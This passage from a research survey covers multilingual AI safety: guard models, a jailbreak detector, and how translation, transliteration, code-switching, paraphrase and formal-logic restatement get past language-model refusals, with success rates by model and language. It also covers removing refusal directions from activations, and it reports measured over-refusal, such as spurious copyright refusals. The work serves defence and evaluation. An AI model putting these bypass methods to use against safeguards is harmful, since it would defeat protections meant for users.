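In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built training and test data for Polish guard models. They collected more than 7,000 texts, mostly replies from chat models. They used Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, to give each text an initial label, which annotators then corrected. Three annotators labelled the first 100 texts independently and agreed closely. The training set has 6,487 texts, and the test set has 900, with 50 for each of 14 hazard categories and 200 safe ones.

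For a second test set, Krasnodębska and colleagues made 1 to 20 small changes to each text, including typos, missing diacritics and scanning errors. They didn't deliberately change grammatical forms here either.

They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

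F1 combines precision, which falls when a guard raises false alarms, and recall, which falls when it misses harmful texts. Each score below is the mean of the F1 for unsafe texts and the F1 for safe texts, on a scale from 0 to 100. A guard that labelled everything unsafe would score 43.8.

| Guard | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on PL-Guard data | 92.7 | 91.3 |
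| HerBERT, trained on PL-Guard and translated data | 93.5 | 87.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the same combined data | 93.8 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, without the extra training | 84.0 | 75.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1, given only the category names | 81.2 | 55.9 |

HerBERT, a small Polish language model, performed best on the altered texts, but its training and test texts came from the same collection. On a Polish translation of WildGuard, another safety test, HerBERT trained only on PL-Guard scored 67.8, while the original Llama Guard scored 78.4. Adding translated training data raised HerBERT's score to 82.8. HerBERT seems robust to typos in familiar kinds of text but less reliable when the kind of text changes.

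Specialising in one language doesn't always make a model more robust. Two Arabic models, AraBERT and MARBERT, had the worst and best results respectively on text with added diacritics. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested sentiment classifiers on reworded Bangla texts and found that MuRIL, which covers many Indian languages, was markedly more robust than models built for Bangla alone.

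### Guard models for many languages

*PolyGuard* (2025) introduced guard models for 17 languages, including Polish, along with 1.91 million training conversations and a test set of about 29,000 examples. Qwen3Guard, from the makers of the Qwen chat models, labels texts as safe, unsafe or "controversial". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), controversial texts count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so the same model can have two error rates.

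*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares several guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. These are F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts:

| Guard | English | Russian | Arabic | Other languages (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 63.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.8 | 65.0 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 91.6 | 91.8 | 88.1 | 83.7 |

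WildGuard and ShieldGemma are mainly English guards, so their lower scores in other languages are unsurprising. The full table lists one version of Qwen3Guard twice with different scores, so small differences between scores in the table may not be meaningful. The size of the gap between languages also depends on the test. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a far smaller gap for WildGuard, with scores of 82.2 in English and 78.0 in Arabic.

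Llama Guard's scores are similar across languages, but only because it misses most of the toxic prompts in all of them. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard had 95.5% precision and 29.4% recall on RTP-LX, meaning it was almost always right when it flagged a prompt but missed about seven in ten harmful ones. This may be partly because its categories focus more on crimes and dangerous advice than on toxic language.

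*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports newer results on PolyGuard's test set, which has the same 1,709 conversations in each of its 17 languages. The guard, which screens replies, had an average F1 of 83.1, compared with 78.1 for a Qwen3Guard model five times its size. Scores for the European languages, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean were all within 4.4 points of the English score. Thai was lower, at 73.9, and Hindi was lowest, at 64.2. The guard missed 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

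This pattern doesn't match how much words change form in each language. The European group includes Polish, whose nouns have many forms, while Thai words hardly change. Rich inflection therefore need not make a guard much worse when the language is well represented in its training data.

Languages outside these 17 may have larger gaps. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tested guard models in African languages, found that every model family scored highest in English.

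Some guards fail by blocking too much. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) used translated instructions to test guards that check the actions of AI agents. Open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more after translation. The guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. English tests showed neither problem. The Swahili and Amharic results are less certain because nobody on the team could read those languages.

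### Grouping jailbreaks by purpose

In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed MLJailDe, a detector meant to recognise jailbreaks in any language. It covers English and ten other languages: Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Javanese, Malayalam, Marathi, Swahili, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. They started with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and translated them with a language model. They kept translations that matched the original after back-translation and still worked as intended, which left 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks.

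The detector turns each prompt into a list of 128 numbers. Training pulls prompts of the same class together, whatever their language, and pushes jailbreaks away from harmless prompts. For a prompt *i*, this contrastive loss is

*L*₁(*i*) = −average over *p* of log( exp(*s*ᵢₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(*s*ᵢₐ / τ) )

The average covers every prompt *p* of the same class in the training batch, and the sum covers every other prompt *a* in the batch. The term *s* is the similarity between two prompts, with a maximum of 1, and τ is set to 0.1. If a Tamil jailbreak has a similarity of 0.9 to an English jailbreak and 0.7 to a harmless prompt, and the batch contains nothing else, its loss is about 0.13. If its similarity to the harmless prompt falls to 0.3, the loss drops to about 0.002.

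A second loss, *L*₂, penalises wrong labels and gives each jailbreak 1.8 times the weight of a harmless prompt, because jailbreaks are rarer in the data. The total loss is

*L* = 0.55 × *L*₁ + 0.45 × *L*₂

The test used 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts in each of the eleven languages. MLJailDe's best run had a recall of 97.3% and a precision of 99.7%, which corresponds to 9 missed jailbreaks out of 330 and one false alarm. Over five runs, its F1 averaged 97.3%, compared with 98.5% in the best run. The best run's score equals the highest score on the test prompts during training, so the choice of settings may have inflated it.

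Most of the improvement came from the translated training data. With English training data alone, the detector caught only 10.6% of the jailbreaks. An ordinary classifier trained on the translated data without either of the special losses reached an F1 of 96.8%, almost the same as MLJailDe's five-run average.

Jiang and colleagues also left each language out of training in turn and tested on it. Recall was lowest in Burmese, at 83.3%, and at least 93.3% in all the others. Recall in Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, which build long words from chains of suffixes, was about as high as in the rest, although related languages remained in the training data each time. With 30 jailbreaks per language, each miss lowers recall by 3.3 points, so only the Burmese result stands out.

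### Translating into English before screening

A developer can also translate all text into English and use an English guard. In *X-Guard* (2025), one component identifies the language, a second translates the text if necessary, and a third evaluates the English version. All 58 spellings of *kitap* then become *book* or *books*, and the guard needs safety data in only one language.

Translating a message before filtering it may lose the harmful meaning or introduce one that wasn't there. *CultureGuard* (2025) deals with this problem in training data by translating texts back into English and discarding those whose safety label has changed. A live filter can't discard difficult messages and has to decide what to do with each one. The chat model still receives the original message, so it may understand a harmful request that the translator got wrong.

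Translation systems can themselves be sensitive to word forms, as the large losses in the Morpheus experiments showed, though those systems date from before 2020. Running an extra model also takes time and money. Tan and colleagues objected to a similar idea, correcting the grammar of every input first, because they estimated it would double the computing resources needed.

In PL-Guard, Krasnodębska and colleagues tested guard models on Polish texts and on English translations of the same texts. Llama Guard 3, without extra training, scored 84.0 on the Polish originals and 78.6 on the translations. GPT-4o-mini, given definitions of the hazard categories, fell from 85.9 to 79.9. However, Llama Guard's score for identifying the right hazard category rose from 45.9 to 56.1 with translation. Nobody checked the translations by hand, so poor translation may explain some of the losses.

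Translating replies into English before screening can help more in languages where the guard performs poorly. HaloGuard 2.0 caught 95.4% of harmful replies in English and 77.8% in Hindi. If the harm remains recognisable in a share *t* of harmful Hindi replies after translation, and the guard catches those as reliably as English originals, it would catch *t* × 95.4% of all harmful Hindi replies. That is more than it catches directly only if *t* is above about 82%. In a language where the guard already catches 93% directly, *t* would have to exceed about 97%. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* lists translation before screening as a possible remedy for over-blocking too, but does not test it.

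## Changing script, mixing languages and rephrasing

Besides translating a harmful request, an attacker can spell it in another alphabet, translate only a few of its words, or rephrase it in the same language. Each method changes only some properties of the text, so comparing success rates can help show which properties a model's refusals depend on.

The table applies six operations to a harmless sentence, "There is a library near the station", with Russian as the second language.

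| Operation | Result | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full translation | Рядом с вокзалом есть библиотека. | Language and, here, script | Meaning |
| Transliteration | Ryadom s vokzalom yest biblioteka. | Script | The Russian words and grammar |
| Code-switching | There is a библиотека near the station. | Language of some words | The rest of the sentence |
| Round-trip translation | Возле вокзала есть библиотека. | Some wording of the translation | Language and, usually, meaning |
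| Paraphrase | You'll find a library close to the station. | Wording | Language and meaning |
| Formal logic | ∃x (Library(x) ∧ Near(x, station)) | Sentence form | Meaning and some ordinary words |

In round-trip translation, software translates the English into Russian, back into English and into Russian again. The formula means "there is an x such that x is a library and x is near the station".

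All six operations also change the tokens. A common Russian word may be a single token in Cyrillic but several in Latin letters, so if a model refuses less after transliteration, the cause could be either the new script or the different tokenization. The same problem limited IndicJR's comparison of tokenization with jailbreak success.

### Arabic in Latin letters

Many Arabic speakers type messages in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that English lacks. In this chat spelling, often called Arabizi, "morning" is *9ba7*. Learners and reference works use a more formal transliteration with accented letters, in which the same word is *ṣbāḥ*.

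Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, tested these spellings on GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Claude 3 Sonnet. They translated the 520 AdvBench requests into Arabic, corrected the translations and converted them letter by letter. They also tried a chat spelling without digits. They then sorted the replies by hand, because a reply could look relevant but answer a different question. These are GPT-4's results in percent, with the last column calculated from the others:

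| Spelling | Refused | Only translated or converted | Misunderstood | Unsafe | Unsafe, as a share of refusals and unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 95.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Transliteration | 35.8 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 12.1 | 25.3 |
| Chat spelling without digits | 32.3 | 11.2 | 46.3 | 10.2 | 24.0 |
| Chat spelling with digits | 17.1 | 18.5 | 61.0 | 3.5 | 16.8 |

Transliteration reduced refusals by 59.4 percentage points but raised unsafe replies by only 9.6. In most of the other cases, GPT-4 misunderstood the request or just translated it. Judging by the last column, GPT-4 also became less reliable at refusing the requests it did understand. Chat spelling with digits produced the fewest unsafe replies of the three Latin spellings, probably because GPT-4 understood it least.

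Claude 3 Sonnet's unsafe rate was 0.2% in Arabic script, 2.9% in transliteration, 4.6% in chat spelling without digits and 1.9% with digits. It still refused 90% of the transliterated requests, but at least 14% of these refusals cited copyright for requests that didn't ask for copyrighted material. It also cited copyright when asked in transliterated Arabic for a blog post encouraging friendship and love.

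Unusual spelling had a small effect in English too. When Al Ghanim and colleagues replaced some English letters with digits, GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.4% to 3.5%.

The most effective remedy in the study was an instruction telling GPT-4 to convert the text to standard Arabic and then translate it into English before answering. The unsafe rate for transliterated requests fell from 12.1% to 0.8% (63 replies to 4), and refusals rose from 35.8% to 83.3%. GPT-4 could therefore recognise many of these requests as harmful after rewriting them in a familiar form. The test covered only harmful requests, so GPT-4 may also have refused more harmless ones.

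### Four operations on the same requests

*Minionese*, from July 2026, applies full translation, transliteration, code-switching and round-trip translation to the same 385 AdvBench requests. Each request has a harmless partner with the same sentence structure. The benchmark covers 18 languages in four tiers, based on how much training text they have. The three models tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, are small and date from 2024.

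With full translation, attacks on Llama had an average success rate of about 8% in the top tier of languages, which includes English, German and Chinese, and over 70% in the two lowest tiers. The rate reached 97% in isiZulu and 100% in Yoruba. In the lowest tier, the average was nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya.

Transliteration worked best in languages that have plenty of text but don't normally use Latin letters. Attacks in romanised Korean had a success rate of 98% on Aya and 99% on Llama, and attacks in romanised Chinese had a rate of 97% on Llama. The rate was near zero in several languages that already use Latin letters, including French, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba.

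The high rates probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. WildGuard classified the replies after translation into English, and any reply not classed as a refusal counted as a success. A separate check removed very short replies and replies in the wrong language, but a fluent answer to a misread request would pass. Under the same rule, GPT-4's rate for transliterated Arabic in the 2024 study would have been 64.2% instead of 12.1%. Romanised Chinese is easy to misread without tone marks, since *mai* can then mean "buy" or "sell", and the example in *Minionese* omits the marks.

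The near-zero rates are also questionable. The benchmark converts Romance languages such as French to Cyrillic and the others to Latin letters. Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba already use Latin letters, so romanising them should change little more than accents and other marks. Yet Qwen's success rate fell from 90% to 0% in Scottish Gaelic and from 75% to 0% in Yoruba. Removing accents is unlikely to restore a model's refusals so completely. Confusion wouldn't explain the fall either, because confused replies count as successes. A missing result or a processing error seems more likely.

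The French result is more informative, if it is correct. French in Cyrillic letters must be far rarer in training data than romanised Korean, but the models refused it every time. This would mean that an unfamiliar spelling is not enough to get past safety training.

The paper also reports a sharp drop in refusals between the second and third tiers, from 75–88% of cases to 31–50%, depending on the model. The third tier contains only Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, and plain translation into Swahili succeeded at least 95% of the time on Qwen and Aya, so one language may account for much of the change. Some of the figures are inconsistent. Aya reportedly complied in 95% of cases in the lowest tier, but its average success rate there for plain translation was only about 35%.

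### Mixing languages in one request

In ordinary code-switching, speakers often combine the grammar of both languages. A Turkish office worker might write *meeting'e geç kaldım*, "I was late for the meeting", with the Turkish case ending *-e* on the English noun.

The cruder method in *Minionese* translates only the words that distinguish a harmful request from its harmless partner and leaves the rest in English. If the pair were "Please water the plants" and "Please move the plants", only *water* and *move* would change. The paper's examples look like word-for-word translations, which can easily get the grammar wrong. A program translating *water* alone into Turkish might choose the noun *su* instead of the verb *sula*.

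Of the four operations, code-switching varied least between tiers. In the lowest tier, its success rates were:

| Language | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 82% | 62% |
| isiZulu | 85% | 62% |
| Guaraní | 46% | 42% |

The paper calls code-switching the strongest operation in this tier. That may be true for Aya, but plain translation had higher rates than code-switching on Llama in both Yoruba and isiZulu.

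Code-switching might vary less because most of the request stays in English, which all three models handle well. But a model that can't process the translated words can't distinguish the harmful request from its harmless partner. It effectively receives something like "Please … the plants", interprets it as harmless and gives a helpful reply, which counts as a successful attack. The paper suggests instead that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the input language, but leaves direct tests of this to future work. Checking whether the replies addressed the harmful meaning would help to separate the two explanations.

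Other work provides some evidence that code-switching weakens refusals. According to the literature review in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that it raised unsafe response rates in ten languages.

### Round-trip translation and paraphrase

Round-trip translation often worked better than a single translation in languages with a moderate amount of text. *Minionese* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 51% in Korean on Aya and from 15% to 48% in Hindi on Llama. The paper suggests that the extra steps make the wording more natural, which makes the model worse at detecting harm.

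These increases are surprisingly large for such a small change. In the paper's French example, the final version differs from the first translation by only one short preposition. Repeated machine translation can blur a request's meaning, and models refuse milder requests less often. Comparing the meaning of the first and final versions would show whether the models failed to refuse harmful requests or answered less harmful ones.

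*How I Aligned Your Model*, from October 2026, compares paraphrases with direct translations on a much larger scale. The researchers replaced the harmful phrases in English requests with labelled slots, translated the remaining frame, and wrote two paraphrases of it in each language. They then filled the slots in each version with up to five different sets of phrases. For example, the harmless frame "Where can I buy … in …?" could be paraphrased as "Which shops in … sell …?" The inserted phrases take whatever endings the language needs, such as Turkish *Ankara'da* for "in Ankara" and *İzmir'de* for "in İzmir".

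The main comparison used 500 requests from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, in 44 languages including English. Another used 200 requests from HarmBench in 60 languages. The table gives attack success rates for WildGuardMix in percent and, for both sets, the difference between paraphrase and direct translation in percentage points.

| Model | Direct translation | Paraphrase | Difference, WildGuardMix | Difference, HarmBench |
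|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5 | 3.6 | +1.11 | −0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1 | 6.1 | +0.98 | −0.15 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3 | 11.2 | +1.89 | −0.61 |
| Apertus-8B | 9.3 | 10.9 | +1.57 | −1.91 |
| Apertus-70B | 11.7 | 15.4 | +3.69 | −3.10 |

On WildGuardMix, paraphrases succeeded more often than direct translations on all seven models, and for Apertus-70B they did so in all 44 languages. These are rates per attempt, so having two paraphrases for each direct translation doesn't inflate them. On HarmBench, paraphrases succeeded less often than direct translations on six of the seven models.

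The researchers think the difference comes from the kind of request. A HarmBench request is a single direct sentence, so a paraphrase mostly repeats it. Many WildGuardMix requests are long and rely on their framing to get past a refusal, and a paraphrase changes that framing. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. One way to do so would be to shorten the WildGuardMix requests.

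The phrases in the slots also made a large difference. Apertus-70B gave an unsafe reply to 14.4% of the WildGuardMix frames when the researchers used only the first set of phrases, and at least one unsafe reply to 25.8% when they used every set. The models used no random sampling, so the differences came from the text. A test with one version of each request would miss many failures, even in a single language.

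### How much a low success rate means

Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest open models in this comparison, gave unsafe replies to 0.5% or less of the translated requests on average. Paraphrasing changed these rates by at most 0.14 percentage points, and small mistakes by the automatic judge could change them by as much. Statistical tests favoured paraphrases for every model on WildGuardMix, but they counted each language version separately, although all the versions came from the same 500 requests.

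Even these models' rates differed somewhat between languages. On HarmBench, GPT-OSS-20B's rate was 0.2% in English and 3.1% in isiZulu, and Qwen3.5-27B's was 0.3% and 1.2%.

A low success rate per attempt also matters less if an attacker can make many attempts. Each WildGuardMix request had about 600 versions across languages, frames and fills. At least one version succeeded against Qwen3.5-27B for 18% of the requests that it had refused in the original English, and against GPT-OSS-20B for 27%. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, at least one of 600 attempts would succeed for about 84% of requests. Qwen3.5-27B's 18% is far lower, so its failures were concentrated in a small group of requests. Further safety training could well start with those requests.

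Both models had low rates, but GPT-OSS-20B refused many more harmless requests. It refused 31.8% of those based on HarmBench and 45.1% of those based on WildGuardMix, compared with 3.5% and 17.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. These figures may overstate over-refusal, because safety experts who reviewed a sample endorsed only 65% of the "harmless" labels. The study excluded about a quarter of GPT-OSS-20B's results on the harmless WildGuardMix requests, because the model ran out of space while reasoning.

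### Restating a request in formal logic

Rewriting a request in formal logic changes it much more than paraphrasing does. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compares plain requests with versions restated in formal logic, in ten languages. A model converted the English requests into formulas, and the researchers translated only the names inside them. In the harmless example above, they would translate *Library* and *Near* but leave the symbols unchanged. The restated requests also presented the task as work in formal semantics.

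The table shows unsafe responses to the 200 HarmBench requests. The ranges cover English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The last two columns show how many percentage points the restatement added or removed.

| Model | Plain requests (%) | Logical restatement (%) | Change in English | Change in Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0–8.0 | 44.0–65.0 | +57.0 | +50.5 |
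| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5–6.0 | 2.5–29.5 | 0.0 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0–39.5 | 27.5–63.0 | +57.5 | −8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5–47.5 | 12.0–80.0 | +68.5 | −28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0–49.5 | 27.0–66.5 | +53.0 | −22.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0–54.0 | 30.5–74.0 | +68.0 | −10.0 |

GPT-4o refused most plain requests in all ten languages, but logical restatement was effective in every one. On the four small and medium-sized open models, restatement raised the unsafe rate sharply in English and lowered it in Telugu. These models already gave unsafe replies to 35.5% to 50.0% of plain Telugu requests, which left less room for an increase, and the more elaborate prompts were harder for them to understand. Averaged over the models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for logical restatements.

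The Telugu result partly depends on the test set. On AdvBench, logical restatement raised Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate in Telugu from 51.2% to 77.7%, and it lowered the rates of the other three open models much less than on HarmBench.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the restatement better. It usually explained why the action was dangerous and sometimes explained how to read the formula without giving harmful help. Its rate stayed at 6.0% in English but rose from 6.0% to 29.5% in Swahili. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 are older models, so these rates don't describe current systems.

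The logical form only partly explained the attack's success. Replacing the names in the formulas with synonyms often changed the unsafe rates considerably. GPT-4o also judged its own replies, although native speakers checked samples in nine of the ten languages.

The researchers also tested two defences, one of which instructed the model to check its own reply. This instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate for logical restatements in English from 61.0% to about 20%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 74.0% to 71.5%. Smaller models may be less able to follow such an instruction.

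The other defence was a classifier that screened replies. A rewritten request can hide its purpose from an input filter, but a useful harmful reply still has to state the harmful content. The researchers trained versions of the classifier only on Qwen2.5-7B's replies to plain requests. The best version reached an F1 of 0.87 on all the models' replies to logical restatements, but only 0.68 on other models' replies to plain requests. Part of this difference arises because a classifier's precision tends to be higher when more of the replies are unsafe.

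### When the rewriting matters more than the language

The choice of language usually affected the rate more than paraphrasing did. On WildGuardMix, paraphrasing raised Olmo-3.1-32B's rate by 1.9 points on average, while moving from English to Swahili raised it by 15 points, from 4.1% to 19.1%. Paraphrasing raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate by one point, but its rate ranged from 0.6% in Hungarian to 14.1% in Japanese.

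By contrast, restating requests in formal logic raised GPT-4o's rate by 40 to 60 points, while the language of a plain request changed it by at most 5. Rewriting seems to matter most when a model reliably refuses plain requests in many languages and can also understand the rewritten version. When a model often fails to refuse plain requests in a language, simple translation may work as well or better.

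The effects of rewriting and language can also combine. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* includes a second attack, which adds instructions meant to prevent a refusal. On HarmBench, it never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English, but it succeeded 44.0% of the time in Turkish, 45.0% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. Sonnet 4 gave unsafe replies to no more than 6.0% of plain requests in these languages, so testing the attack only in English, or testing only plain translated requests, would have missed the weakness. The pattern isn't limited to low-resource languages, since Chinese has plenty of training text.

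The pattern was different on GPT-4o, where the attack's rates were 15.0% in English, 5.0% in Turkish and 82.0% in Bengali. The researchers used a version of the attack designed for GPT-4o, so its strength in English may not be typical of attacks designed for other languages.

*How I Aligned Your Model* tested jailbreak wording on newer open models, using HarmBench requests adapted to local settings. The wording clearly raised success rates per attempt for the Apertus and Llama models, but not for Olmo or Qwen. Testing only plain requests can be misleading. Apertus-v1.5-8B gave unsafe replies to only 1.8% of the locally adapted requests without jailbreak wording, but to 24.6% with it.

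Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 0.1% even with jailbreak wording. But it refused 31.1% of harmless requests that included the same wording, up from 3.5% without it, which suggests that it reacts partly to signs of a jailbreak and not only to the harm in a request.

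## Recognising harm and refusing inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The reply alone doesn't show which. Here, "recognise" means only that the model's internal activity differs measurably between harmful and harmless requests. A model that doesn't recognise harmful requests in Yoruba probably needs more training in the language, while one that does may need only an adjustment.

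### A direction and a score

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To find a harmfulness direction, researchers record the activations at one token near the end of each prompt. They average them over many harmful requests (*μ*ₕ) and many harmless ones (*μ*ₙ), subtract, and divide the difference by its length:

*v* = (*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₙ) / ‖*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₙ‖

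A request's score is the projection of its activations *h*(*x*) onto this direction. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If harmful English requests averaged (4.8, 6.4) and harmless ones (0.6, 0.8), the difference would be (4.2, 5.6). Dividing this by its length, 7, would give the direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average would score 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.8 × 6.4 = 8, and the harmless average would score 1. A harmful request in a low-resource language would score 4 if its activations were (4, 2).

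Now suppose that the model refuses any request with a score above 5:

| Requests | Average score | Does the model refuse the average request? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 8 | Yes |
| Harmful, low-resource language | 4 | No |
| Harmless, either language | 1 | No |

In the low-resource language, a cut-off of 2.5 would separate the harmful and harmless averages, so the activations do contain information about harm, but the model refuses only at a score of 5 or higher. Adding 2 × *v* to the activations would raise the harmful average from 4 to 6, enough for a refusal, and the harmless average from 1 to 3. Adding 5 × *v* would raise the harmless average to 6 and cause over-refusal. If the harmful requests had also averaged 1, no cut-off on this score would have separated the averages.

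Real scores vary around their averages, and real models don't have such a sharp threshold. But researchers add directions to activations in this way, and they remove them by subtracting *s*(*x*) × *v*, which leaves a score of 0. A direction is a refusal direction if removing it reduces refusals and adding it produces them. The same difference of averages can also meet this definition, so one paper may call it a refusal direction and another a harmfulness direction.

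*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that a model's internal signals for harmfulness and refusal can differ. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's request. Activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the markers grouped by whether the model refused. The two groupings didn't always match closely. In a task designed to distinguish the two signals, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations had the opposite effect from adding the refusal direction. Deleting the markers cut a Llama 3 model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, so refusing a request recognised as harmful seems to depend partly on those tokens.

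### Refusal directions shared across languages

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction could switch refusals on and off in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the English direction also worked in other languages. They machine-translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset, and tested several open models on 572 harmful requests per language.

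Removing the English direction caused the models to comply with most harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more. The directions were nearly parallel across languages, so the models seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages.

Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba but 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

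If languages share a refusal mechanism, something else must explain why translated requests get past it. Wang and colleagues point to the models' activations, which separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two groups, and shifting their activations towards those of refused requests made the models refuse nearly all of them. But the silhouette score, which measures overall separation by how tightly each group clusters and how far apart the groups are, predicts failures poorly. Llama's score was lower in German (0.22) than in Yoruba (0.32) or English (0.50), yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

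Since Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated it with Belarusian, Bashkir (a relative of Turkish) and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. These are the percentages of harmful requests with which the model complied:

| Language | Unmodified model | English direction removed | English direction added |
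|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

Adding the direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so the refusal mechanism works to some extent in these languages. Directions taken from the two languages themselves were much weaker. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only from 4.9% to 5.9%. Ivanova concludes that such directions don't reliably change refusals in any language. That seems too strong for the Tajik direction, since removing it raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%.

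The method may partly explain the weak results. Wang and colleagues built their directions only from harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse, and few requests in Bashkir would qualify. Ivanova also took her directions from layer 30, but similarity to the English direction peaked at about layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. Looking at a single layer can miss a signal that is present at another.

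### Harm that the model detects but doesn't refuse

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the two explanations more directly. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, with Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba as the low-resource group. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused:

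| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| **Average** | **87.9** | **78.9** | **43.9** |

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the scoring. Aziz and colleagues report that Gemma refused 66.6% of harmful Yoruba requests, while Wang and colleagues' figures imply 43.4%. The two studies used different judge models. In a check of 600 replies, Aziz and colleagues' judge erred mostly by labelling non-refusals as refusals, so the true drop in refusals may be larger than the table suggests.

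Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together. They chose the layer where removing this direction reduced refusals most, which was layer 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma. They then tested whether the direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages, using the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all.

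Qwen's activations distinguished harmful Amharic requests from harmless ones, but its refusals had no useful connection with harm. It refused 4.4% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless ones.

As in the invented example, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the direction, the models refused many more of these requests, but they needed larger amounts than for requests in high-resource languages. The models still did not refuse some requests.

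These results show that many of the failures occur even though the model's activations contain some information about harm. The paper's title goes further. Activations often contain information that a researcher can read but the model doesn't use. Adding enough of a refusal direction can also make a model refuse almost anything, so restoring refusals this way doesn't prove that a low score caused the original failure.

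### Weaker signals in Yoruba, isiZulu, Hausa and Twi

The *Minionese* benchmark also includes probes, simple classifiers that try to tell harmful from harmless requests by a model's activations, trained separately for each language and layer. In most languages, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. In Yoruba and isiZulu, they performed close to chance in the late layers of all three models.

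In the same analysis, the angle between each language's harm signal and the English one was about 40° to 65° for high-resource languages and 85° to 90° for the lowest tier. In a space with several thousand dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles, so the lowest-tier signals had little in common with the English one.

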